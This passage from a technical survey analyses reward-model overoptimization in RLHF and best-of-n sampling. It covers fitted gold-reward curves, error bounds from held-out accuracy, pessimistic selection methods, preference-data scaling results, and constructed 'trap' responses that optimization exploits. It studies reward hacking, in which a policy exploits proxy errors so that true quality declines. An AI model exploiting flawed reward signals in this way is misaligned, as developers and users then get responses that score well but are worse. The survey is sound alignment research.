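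| Gold reward at KL distance (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Power law, γ = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Stretched parabola | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Parabola in d | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0 |

From 1 to 100 nats, the first three curves stay within about 0.04 of each other. Telling them apart would take very precise measurements, or runs that continue far beyond the peak. The ordinary parabola is easier to rule out, because it starts more slowly and falls much faster after the peak. Gao and colleagues' data therefore support a curve that rises early and declines slowly, but a derivation that produced a small power or a stretched parabola instead of ln d would fit them about as well.

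Measuring the score part would narrow the options. Researchers could compute the KL distance between the distribution of proxy rewards at each stage of training and the distribution under the reference policy, then subtract it from the total KL distance. Once training had pushed most responses above the scores in the reference sample, they would have to extrapolate the reference policy's upper tail.

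### Theories of the training path

Recent theory describes parts of the training path. Shang and colleagues track the gold reward during policy-gradient training and show that some reward errors make it rise faster. For instance, a proxy that wrongly gives a mediocre response a low score can keep the policy from getting stuck on that response when it is more likely than the best one. They classify errors by their effect on training but don't derive a curve of gold reward against KL distance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives how each response's probability changes over time under a KL-penalized objective when the policy has separate parameters for every response. Such equations could supply the within-score part, once someone specifies the starting probabilities and the reward errors.

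*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a full curve, but for average training reward over time. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The paper models the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring with friction, whose coefficients depend on the training settings and one measured curvature. The oscillator model fitted training rewards with an R² of at least 0.91 for three language models and two group sizes. Because it assumes that the average reward alone summarizes the policy, it leaves out the within-score part and can't predict how gold reward and proxy reward diverge.

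None of these papers derives d(α − β ln d), which remains an empirical formula.

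## Testing what held-out error bounds can say

The derivations so far start from detailed assumptions about how large reward errors are, how often they occur and which responses they affect. Developers usually know only an average over examples held out from the reward model's training, such as its mean squared error or the share of pairs it orders correctly. Such an average limits how far the gold reward can fall behind the proxy reward, but the limit grows so fast with n that almost any curve soon satisfies it.

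### From average error to a limit on the gap

Suppose the mean squared reward error over the reference policy's responses is ε², and the errors average zero. A policy π multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w = π/π₀. The average error of its responses is therefore the reference policy's average of w times the error. This is also the gap between the gain in proxy reward and the gain in gold reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

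gap ≤ ε √(average of w²).

For best-of-n, w is n u^(n−1) at quantile u. The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), the chi-squared bound plus 1, which gives

gap ≤ ε n/√(2n − 1).

With gold rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a proxy with ε = 0.1 is very accurate. If its errors were normal and independent of quality, it would order 97% of pairs as the gold model does. Yet the limit on the gap is 0.23 at n = 10, 0.71 at n = 100, 2.2 at n = 1,000 and 17 at n = 60,000. For large n, the limit is close to ε√(n/2). Each nat of KL distance multiplies n by e, so the limit grows like e^(KL/2). The fitted gap grows far more slowly. If the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d and the gold reward follows d(α − βd), the gap is only quadratic in d.

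Subtracting the limit on the error from the proxy's gain gives a guaranteed minimum for the gold reward. For a normal proxy with standard deviation 1, this minimum is 1.31 at n = 10, 1.80 at n = 100 and 1.00 at n = 1,000, and it is negative from about n = 2,500. The minimum rises and then falls like a gold curve, but its fall doesn't show that the gold reward falls. The minimum falls because the limit on the error grows, whether or not the error itself does.

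Under best-of-n, w never exceeds n. Reinforcement learning puts no such limit on w, and limiting KL distance isn't a substitute. Suppose one response in 10¹⁰ has an error of 10,000 and the rest have none, so that ε is again 0.1. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to those responses is only 0.17 nats from the reference policy, but its gap is 100. Unless rewards are bounded, mean squared error and KL distance together don't bound the gap.

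### Errors too rare for a held-out test

A better argument from ε alone couldn't tighten the best-of-n limit by much. Suppose a proxy scores every response correctly except those it ranks in its top 0.1%, which get 3 points too many. Then ε is √(0.001 × 9) = 0.095. Best-of-1,000 picks from the top 0.1% about 63% of the time, so the gap is 1.9, while the limit is 2.1.

A test on random pairs would be unlikely to detect this error. Only 0.2% of pairs (1 − 0.999²) include a response from the top 0.1%, so the error changes the proxy's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 1.4 points.

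The same proxy is far below the limit at other values of n. Its gap is 0.03 at n = 10, where the limit is 0.22, and 3.0 at n = 60,000, where the limit is 16. A different pattern of errors comes close to the limit at each n. For any fixed proxy, the gap eventually grows more slowly than √n, because the top 1/n of responses contains a shrinking share of the squared error. The e^(KL/2) growth therefore describes how the limit set by ε grows with n and doesn't predict any proxy's curve.

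### Coverage and the best n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a theory of how well any selection method can do. It assumes that gold and proxy rewards lie between 0 and R and that the proxy has mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses to a given prompt. It compares the method with some good policy π*, the comparator, and defines the method's regret as the comparator's average gold reward minus the method's.

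Regret depends on how often the reference policy produces the comparator's responses. The paper measures this with the coverage coefficient C, the average of π*/π₀ over the comparator's responses, which is high when coverage is poor. C equals the average of w² for the comparator, or 1 plus the comparator's chi-squared divergence. A comparator that draws from the best 5% of the reference policy's responses has C = 20.

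Their first result is a lower bound that applies to every method. When C is at least 16, some combination of gold reward, proxy and comparator gives a regret of at least ¼ε√C. The proof uses a proxy that scores every response 0. It sets the gold reward of each response in proportion to (π* − π)/π₀, where π is whatever policy the method produces, and scales the rewards so that the mean squared error is ε². Gold rewards are therefore positive exactly where the comparator π* is more likely than π. If π has moved far from the reference policy, the comparator is the reference policy. Otherwise, the comparator is a mixture of the reference policy and a more concentrated one.

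The construction doesn't keep the gold reward between 0 and R, so the bound is meaningful only where it is well below R. The construction's proxy also carries no information, so the result shows how little ε and C can guarantee by themselves, and a real proxy may do much better.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R C ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided n is at least a constant times C ln(R/ε). The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain responses as good as the comparator's. The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, which is slightly looser here because the proof uses only the fact that w never exceeds n.

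To get the first term, the proof uses a helper that approximately imitates the comparator by choosing from the same n candidates. The helper accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to π*/π₀, capped at 1. Best-of-n always picks a response whose proxy reward is at least as high as that of the helper's response. The regret of best-of-n therefore has only three sources: the helper's error in imitating the comparator, the proxy's errors on the helper's responses, and the proxy's errors on the responses that best-of-n picks.

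The two terms balance when n is about (R C ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then at most about (R C ε² ln(R/ε))^(1/3). With R = 1, C = 20, ε = 0.01 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the best n is about 440 and the upper bound on regret is 0.42. The lower bound for all methods is 0.011. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the best n by roughly 6, which adds about 1.8 nats to the KL distance at which the guarantee is strongest.

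### The proof that a large n can fail

A simple example in the paper's appendix shows that the growing term isn't just slack in the proof. For a chosen sample size N, the prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The rest | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1/C | 1 | 1 − ε√(C/2) |
| Trap | 1/(2N) | 1 − ε√N | 1 |

The example cuts off both error terms at 1. The trap and the good response each contribute ε²/2 to the mean squared error. At n = N, the sample contains the trap with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39%, and best-of-n then always picks it. The regret compared with always giving the good response is therefore at least 0.39 ε√N.

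With N = 1,000, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the trap has a gold reward of 0.68. For this proxy, the average gold reward rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.99 near n = 60, falls to 0.88 at n = 1,000 and levels off at 0.68 once the sample almost always contains the trap. The proof therefore needs a new trap for each n to make the regret grow like √n indefinitely.

A harder construction shows that best-of-n can't match the best possible guarantee. In this family, successive responses become four times rarer under the reference policy but only about twice as rare under the comparator, so the average of π*/π₀ stays small while its maximum becomes very large. A small n misses too many of the comparator's responses, and a large n is vulnerable to traps. For any n that a developer chooses from ε and C alone, some case in the family has regret of at least about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The lower bound for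 all methods shrinks faster, in proportion to ε.

The disadvantage disappears if the maximum of π*/π₀ is not much larger than its average. When answers are either correct or incorrect, the natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The ratio π*/π₀ is then the same for every correct answer, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

### Pessimism

Best-of-n uses n both to find good responses and to limit exposure to errors. The method that Huang and colleagues propose separates these functions. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus κ times half the chi-squared divergence, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this pessimism because the penalty grows with the largest error that the held-out average would allow. The optimal weight for a response is

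w = max(0, (r̂ − t)/κ),

with the threshold t chosen so that the weights average 1. Under exponential tilting, by contrast, the weight grows exponentially with the proxy reward.

For example, suppose the proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.005. The threshold is then 0.9, and the weight rises linearly from 0 at the threshold to 20 at a proxy reward of 1. No response becomes more than 20 times as likely as before, however many samples the method draws.

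To draw from this policy, the method samples n responses and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through sampled responses in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. With enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + κC + ε²/κ.

The best choice, κ = ε/√C, makes all three terms equal, and their sum then matches, up to a constant, the lower bound for all methods. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.13, compared with 0.42 for best-of-n. The guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, although Huang and colleagues note that performance can still fall if it started out better than the guarantee.

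They tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions, using correctness as the gold reward. For each prompt they drew about 20,000 responses and repeatedly took subsets of up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8 nats. The table shows relative changes in accuracy from the reference policy on grade-school mathematics, using the weakest of four reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project.

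| Reference policy | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% |
| Llama 3, 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% |

The standard errors are between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Accuracy for Mistral and Phi-3-Mini falls five to six standard errors below its starting value. A reward error independent of correctness can't lower accuracy below that value, so this reward model's errors must depend on correctness.

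The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned κ for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two perform similarly when n is tuned as well. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised Mistral's accuracy on the same questions by 64% and the pessimistic method by 53%. For one question they plotted this reward model's scores for all the sampled answers, and no incorrect answer scored as high as the best correct one. On such a question, a large n does not harm best-of-n, and a penalty designed for the worst case only hurts performance.

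### Counting misordered pairs

Mean squared error is an awkward measure of a proxy trained on comparisons, because doubling every proxy reward changes ε but not the response that best-of-n picks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) therefore replaces ε² with the pairwise error p, the share of random pairs of responses that the proxy orders differently from the gold reward. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. The paper also replaces the average gold reward with the win rate, the probability that the selected response has a higher gold reward than a random response from the reference policy.

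Since best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, it can make misordered pairs at most n times as common. The win rates under the proxy and gold rewards therefore differ by at most np. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor, the comparator's win rate exceeds that of best-of-n by at most

n p ln(1/p) + E(n/ln(1/p)),

where E(M) is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's. They also prove a lower bound for all methods that matches this limit, apart from the logarithm, when n is well chosen. By this measure, best-of-n is close to optimal, and they show that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler rule of their own.

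Their rule returns a random response from the top 1/M of the sample by proxy reward. Its shortfall is at most about E(M) + Mp + 1/n, which doesn't grow with n. For a comparator that draws from the best 1% of responses, setting M = 100 makes E(M) zero. The proxy must then misorder only 1 pair in 1,000 to keep the remaining loss near 0.1. If a proxy misorders a third of pairs, np already exceeds 1 at n = 4, so the bound for best-of-n guarantees nothing.

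The lower bound doesn't describe a decline either. Its proof uses a case where the proxy undervalues a small set of excellent responses, and the regret comes from the method's failure to favour them rather than from bad responses that the proxy overvalues.

Win rate can also stay high after average gold reward has peaked. In the earlier parabola example, the gold reward was 0.707z − 0.1z² + 0.1 at normal score z. If every response has exactly the gold reward that this formula gives, the proxy misorders two responses only when their normal scores add up to more than 7.07, which happens for 1 pair in 3.5 million. At n = 60,000, np is therefore only 0.017 and the win rate is still above 98%, but the average gold reward peaks near n = 3,000. A pairwise accuracy of almost 100% therefore doesn't rule out a peak in average gold reward, although the decline here is too small to affect the win rate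 much.

### Smoothing the selection

Aminian and colleagues derive a limit for best-of-n that stays finite as n grows. They do it by starting from soft best-of-n, the randomized version with parameter λ, and by measuring error with

λ ln(average of e^(error²/λ)).

For large λ this is the mean squared error, and as λ goes to zero it becomes the largest squared error on any response. In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, let e_max be the largest error, and let C₁ and C₂ be 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of the responses with the highest proxy and gold reward, respectively. The regret compared with always giving the best response is then at most

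e_max(√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R√(½ ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)).

The second term vanishes as n grows, so the limit doesn't increase with n. But the limit uses the worst error instead of an average, and a held-out test can't measure the worst error. The first term is also looser than necessary. If no error exceeds e_max, the response with the highest proxy reward is at most 2e_max worse than the best response, whatever C₁ and C₂ are. In free text, a single response may have a probability of 10⁻²², which makes √C₁ equal to 10¹¹.

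Soft best-of-n has a smaller error measure, but its limit has an extra term, λ ln C₂. Aminian and colleagues give a condition under which some positive λ makes the limit tighter than the one for ordinary best-of-n. A tighter limit doesn't imply a higher gold reward, so they also ran an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and a language-model judge as the gold standard. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the fall.

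### Adding the tail of the error

Information about the tail of the error helps much more than a different average. Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale τ. Applying the entropy inequality to the error instead of the reward gives

gap ≤ τ√(2 KL) = √2 τ d,

where the gap now excludes any average error that the reference policy's responses already had. The limit grows with d instead of e^(KL/2), and it holds for reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n. Mroueh likewise carries the square-root bounds over from proxy to gold rewards, with a deduction for the proxy's overestimation and approximation errors.

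The scale τ can be much larger than ε. For the proxy that overrates its top 0.1% by 3 points, ε is 0.095 but the smallest valid τ is 0.81. With this τ, the limit on the gap is 2.8 at n = 1,000, where the true gap is 1.9. At n = 60,000, the limit is 3.6 and the true gap is 3.0, while the limit from ε is 16.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on τ from a measured gap, namely gap/(√2 d). The next table applies this bound to the parabola example with a standard normal proxy reward. In that example, the reward error is 0.293z + 0.1(z² − 1), so ε is 0.33.

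| n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.62 | 1.28 | 1.91 | 2.98 |
| Limit from ε | 0.75 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 56 |
| Smallest τ that allows the gap | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sub-gamma limit | 0.83 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 3.46 |

The smallest τ that allows the gap keeps rising, which suggests that the error isn't sub-Gaussian. The fitted law also requires a rising τ. If the proxy reward is sd for some slope s, the gap is (s − α)d + βd², so τ must be at least (s − α + βd)/√2. No fixed τ satisfies this at every distance, so a sub-Gaussian error can't produce the fitted decline indefinitely.

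An error with an exponential upper tail can produce a gap that keeps growing like βd². The square of a normal variable has such a tail, and the error in the example is sub-gamma with c = 0.2. The gap is therefore at most √2 σd + cd², the sub-gamma limit from the section on reward tails, with σ = ε. This limit has the same quadratic form as the fitted gap, and here c equals β. In the table, it exceeds the true gap by at most a third. If the error is sub-gamma, the gap can keep growing like βd² only if c is at least β.

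Such an error is compatible with the roughly normal proxy rewards that researchers have measured, because the largest errors can occur on responses with very low gold rewards. The gold rewards that Aouad and colleagues plotted did have longer tails on the low side.

As with reward tails, held-out samples are too small to show the far end of this tail. The whole advantage over ε comes from assuming how the tail continues beyond the samples.

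### Whether held-out accuracy predicts gold reward

Pairwise accuracy does determine the start of a best-of-n curve when answers are either correct or incorrect. Suppose a share q of the answers to a prompt is correct, and the proxy prefers the correct answer in a share a of mixed pairs. Best-of-2 then returns a correct answer with probability

q² + 2q(1 − q)a = q + q(1 − q)(2a − 1).

Accuracy rises if a is above 50% and falls if it is below 50%. For larger samples, the result depends on how the proxy orders larger groups, and a is less informative about that ordering as n grows.

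Few experiments have tested whether held-out scores predict the rest of the curve, and their results are mixed. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data. They plotted validation loss against gold reward under best-of-n and found only weak evidence for this. Results from Coste and colleagues suggest otherwise. Of the five proxies they trained with different random seeds, only the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization.

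Frick, Li and colleagues ran the largest test with human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, a direct alignment method. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen response became the rejected one. The researchers then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

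The nine versions scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale, against 1178 for the original model. Five scored above the original, and four scored below it by less than the margin of error. The reward model's accuracy on individual pairs that people had judged predicted these ratings best. Overall, the new benchmark's correlation with the ratings was 0.77. The reward models' ability to rank 20 language models correctly, which averages over many pairs, barely predicted the ratings. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier test, correlated negatively with them.

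A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. This fits the top-0.1% example, where a small flaw matters because optimization selects for it.

With only nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the best of many tends to look better than it is. More importantly, the experiment used weak selection: each preferred response was the best of 16, and best-of-16 sampling moves at most 1.8 nats from the reference policy. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO, which carries a higher risk of overoptimization, may need a reward model with different properties.

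In the same paper, low accuracy coincided with overoptimization on coding problems, where the gold reward was whether a program passed its tests. Many of the reward models picked worse programs as n rose towards 32. Two of the nine preferred the correct program in only 44% and 49% of mixed pairs. By the formula above, a reward model with accuracy below 50% should lower the share of correct programs even at best-of-2. With 44% accuracy, the share would fall from 50% to 47%. Yet the model trained with that reward model came third of nine in the human vote, so accuracy has to be measured on the kind of prompt on which the optimization will run.

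A more direct test measures the proxy's errors on the responses that optimization will select. For best-of-1,000, this means sampling 1,000 responses per test prompt, scoring them all with the proxy, and getting a gold label only for the highest-scoring one. The labels cost no more than those of an ordinary held-out test, but the result is a measured point on the gold curve rather than a predicted one.

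## Predicting how the curve moves with preference data

Labels used to test a reward model could instead be used to train a better one, so a developer needs to know how much each additional comparison raises the gold curve. Predicting this is also half of the fifth task for a theory, which is to explain the coefficients α and β. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of data but found no formula for it. Aouad and colleagues derived and tested one for the height of the peak.

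### A threshold and a slow trend

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies barely improved on guessing, whatever their size, and optimizing against them gained little gold reward. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't need much less data to pass the threshold. The researchers note that this last result contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be an artefact of their setup.

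They also checked whether the problem with the smallest datasets was too few training steps. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons took as many steps as those four passes and brought the loss to 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more steps.

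In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so accuracy grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the model's size added 1.8 points.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) trained reward models on pairs that matched the best of several sampled responses with either a random one or the worst one. With 16 candidates per pair, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with two candidates, but required twice as many generated responses. The best of 16 responses is preferred to 15 others, so a label identifying it carries more information than a label identifying the better of two.

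### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues start from a large collection of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response an admissible answer with probability p, regardless of its reward. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone has to choose without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy ignores rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The optimized policy can use every label, but its KL distance from the reference policy is at most K nats. Its gain is then at most

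σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the general square-root bound on reward gains. The part with M is new, and its proof takes three steps.

First, M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about responses outside these pairs, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy's gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest R − μ among the admissible compared responses, or zero if none of them is better than average.

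Second, for any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those responses. There are at most 2pM of those responses on average, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

Third, Jensen's inequality says that t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ). Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

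and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The argument never mentions a reward model, so the limit holds however developers turn the labels into a proxy. It also holds for noisy labels, which can't reveal anything about responses that nobody compared.

The quantity p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap, and therefore how useful old comparisons are for a new prompt. If p is 1, every compared response is a candidate for every prompt. If p is 0.001, 10,000 comparisons cover about 20 candidates for a given prompt.

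If p is taken literally, it is zero in most experiments, because a response to one prompt is hardly ever an answer to another. The theorem would then allow no gain. Real reward models do gain on new prompts because they learn features that good responses share, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes, but their model gives no way to calculate it for a real reward model.

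### How close a policy can come

To show that the limit is nearly the best possible, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons on a small set of m ≈ √(2M) responses. They compare every pair in the set, which takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons and gives the full ranking. The reference policy chooses uniformly among the admissible responses in the set. The optimized policy draws a random subset of at most e^K of these responses and picks the highest-ranked one.

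Picking one particular member of a subset of size s, instead of a random one, costs ln s nats. Averaging over the random subsets can't increase that cost, so the policy stays within its budget of K. Its gain is σ times the expected maximum of s standard normals, which approaches σ√(2 ln s) for large s. (For budgets below ln 2, the policy favours the better of two responses slightly.)

The table gives gains in units of σ when K is large enough not to matter.

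| Number of comparisons M | 600 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, p = 1 | 3.77 | 4.45 | 5.16 |
| All-pairs construction, p = 1 | 2.09 | 2.63 | 3.17 |
| Upper limit, p = 0.001 | 1.26 | 2.47 | 3.58 |

With p = 1, multiplying the data by 500 raises the limit by only 37%. For large M, the limit exceeds the construction by a factor of about √2, because ranking m responses fully takes about m²/2 comparisons. A knockout tournament would use comparisons more efficiently, finding the best of 300,001 responses in 300,000 comparisons, for a gain of about 4.6σ. But the model requires a fixed list of pairs, and the pairs in each round of a tournament depend on earlier results.

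With noisy labels, the construction ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they won. The proof shows that the loss from ranking errors goes to zero as m grows, but its bound on this loss is extremely loose. If the noise in the Bradley–Terry labels has the same scale as the rewards, the bound falls below σ only after more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons. With 774 responses, however, a top response's win rate determines its reward to within about 0.15σ, and the actual loss from choosing by win rate is only a few hundredths of σ.

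### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users sent to Chatbot Arena, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all tested values of n.

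They then fitted a + b·f(M) to these heights for four choices of f, using ten values of M between 600 and 300,000. In the noisy condition, they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. These are the R² values for five of the ten settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
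| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between log M and √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fits slightly better with noisy labels, but the difference between the two formulas is not significant with either kind of label. With exact labels, √(log M) fits significantly better for both larger proxies.

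The fits to log M and √(log M) were bound to be close, because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, and √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M there. If the heights followed √(log M) perfectly, log M would still fit them with an R² of 0.998.

The fits also include a free intercept a that isn't in the theorem. A sharper test would fit σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), with σ measured from the gold rewards and p as the only free parameter.

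The results for the smallest proxy count against a threshold near 2,000 comparisons. If the height stayed flat until then and rose linearly with √(log M) afterward, the fit would have an R² of about 0.96, not 0.992. The theoretical limit doesn't predict a threshold either, since it rises most steeply at the smallest M.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts and trained in batches of 600 comparisons, so the numbers of comparisons, prompts and training steps all grew together. M = 600 means two prompts and one training step, while M = 300,000 means 1,000 prompts and 500 steps. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that the number of steps matters little, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the variety of prompts. Training on 300,000 comparisons from two prompts would probably make a much worse reward model than training on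 the same number from 1,000 prompts.

### Whether the peaks lie inside the tested range

The largest sample, n = 8,192, corresponds to a KL distance of 8.0 nats. If p is 1, ln(1 + 2pM) exceeds 8.0 once M passes about 1,500. Beyond that, K sets the upper limit, and adding data leaves it at 4.0σ. M sets the limit over the whole range of M only if p is below 0.005. The all-pairs construction runs out of useful comparisons at 6.7 nats even with M = 300,000 and p = 1, which is below the tested maximum of 8.0 nats.

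The location of the measured peaks therefore matters. Aouad and colleagues count the highest gold reward on the grid as the peak, so if a curve is still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak height is the gold reward of best-of-8,192. They don't list the values of n at which the peaks occur.

In that case the same pattern could arise without any limit from the theorem. Suppose gold and proxy rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that the gold curve never turns down. Pairwise accuracy is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and best-of-8,192 gains 3.80ρ standard deviations of gold reward. Suppose accuracy is 62% with 600 comparisons and rises by 1.1 points per doubling, the rate found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. By 300,000 comparisons, accuracy reaches 72%, ρ rises from 0.37 to 0.63, and the gain rises from 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations. Both √(log M) and log M fit the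 gain over this range with an R² above 0.999.

The positions of the peaks would be a better test than their heights. Under the best-of-n law, if extra data lowers β but leaves α unchanged, the peak's height and the d at which it occurs grow in the same proportion. A height proportional to √(log M) would then put the peak at a KL distance proportional to log M, the same scaling that Aouad and colleagues recommend for the budget K. Nobody has shown that α stays fixed as data grows, and the irregular coefficients that Gao and colleagues found give no particular reason to expect it.

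### A plateau instead of a peak

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the gain and the gain in their construction both stop rising once the budget grows faster than log(pM). Neither falls, so their warning that such a budget risks overoptimization doesn't follow from the model.

The reason is their choice of proxy. They set the proxy reward of each response to its posterior mean, which is the average gold reward it would have given all the labels. The prompt is independent of rewards and labels, so learning which responses are admissible doesn't change these averages. For any policy that chooses on the basis of the labels and the prompt,

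average gold reward = average proxy reward.

A larger K allows more policies, so the highest achievable average proxy reward can't go down. The gold reward equals it and can't go down either. Under best-of-n, too, every increase in n that raises the proxy reward raises the gold reward by the same amount. (The equality is an average over possible rewards and labels, so single prompts can still deviate from it.)

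Decision analysts have long known this remedy. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, and proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends the same for regressional Goodhart, which it illustrates with drafting basketball players by height alone. It adds that exact Bayesian estimates are often intractable. They also deal with extremal Goodhart only if the assumed probabilities reflect the possible risks well enough.

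Removing the disappointment doesn't always improve the choice. With independent normal errors, the posterior mean is a fixed fraction k of the original proxy reward, so best-of-n picks the same responses as before. In the earlier parabola example, the posterior mean is the parabola itself, so responses past the peak rank lower, and the gold reward under best-of-n levels off at 1.35 instead of declining. Gao and colleagues' rescaling of their proxies doesn't change the ranking, so it can't remove a peak.

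Reward models trained on comparisons don't generally produce posterior means. A response that has won its only comparison has a posterior mean 0.56σ above average. Bradley–Terry training with a separate, unrestricted score for each response would push its lead over the loser towards infinity, because a larger lead always makes the observed label more probable. The resulting proxy could rank this response above one that has beaten 773 others and has a posterior mean 3.17σ above average.

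A few errors like this are enough to produce a peak in the same model. In this example, 1% of the reference policy's responses are one-time winners that the proxy ranks above everything else. The proxy correctly orders the remaining responses, which are drawn from 774 fully compared ones. The gold reward under best-of-n rises to about 1.7σ near n = 30, then falls to 1.3σ at n = 100 and 0.56σ by n = 1,000. With a posterior-mean proxy trained on the same labels, the gold reward would keep climbing towards 3.17σ. Both curves stay within the theorem's limit, so the decline depends on how developers turn labels into scores, which the limit doesn't account for.

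### A related model that does decline

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem in which optimization can make things worse than they were at the start. A highly capable agent picks the policy whose outcome has the highest proxy reward. Rewards are again independent across outcomes, and the agent can reach each outcome only with a limited probability, which corresponds to p.

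In the paper's simplest case, outcomes are either safe or unsafe, a share q of them is safe, and the agent can reach each with probability p. To end up in a safe outcome a share v of the time, the agent needs a proxy that carries at least

(1/p) · [v ln(v/q) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

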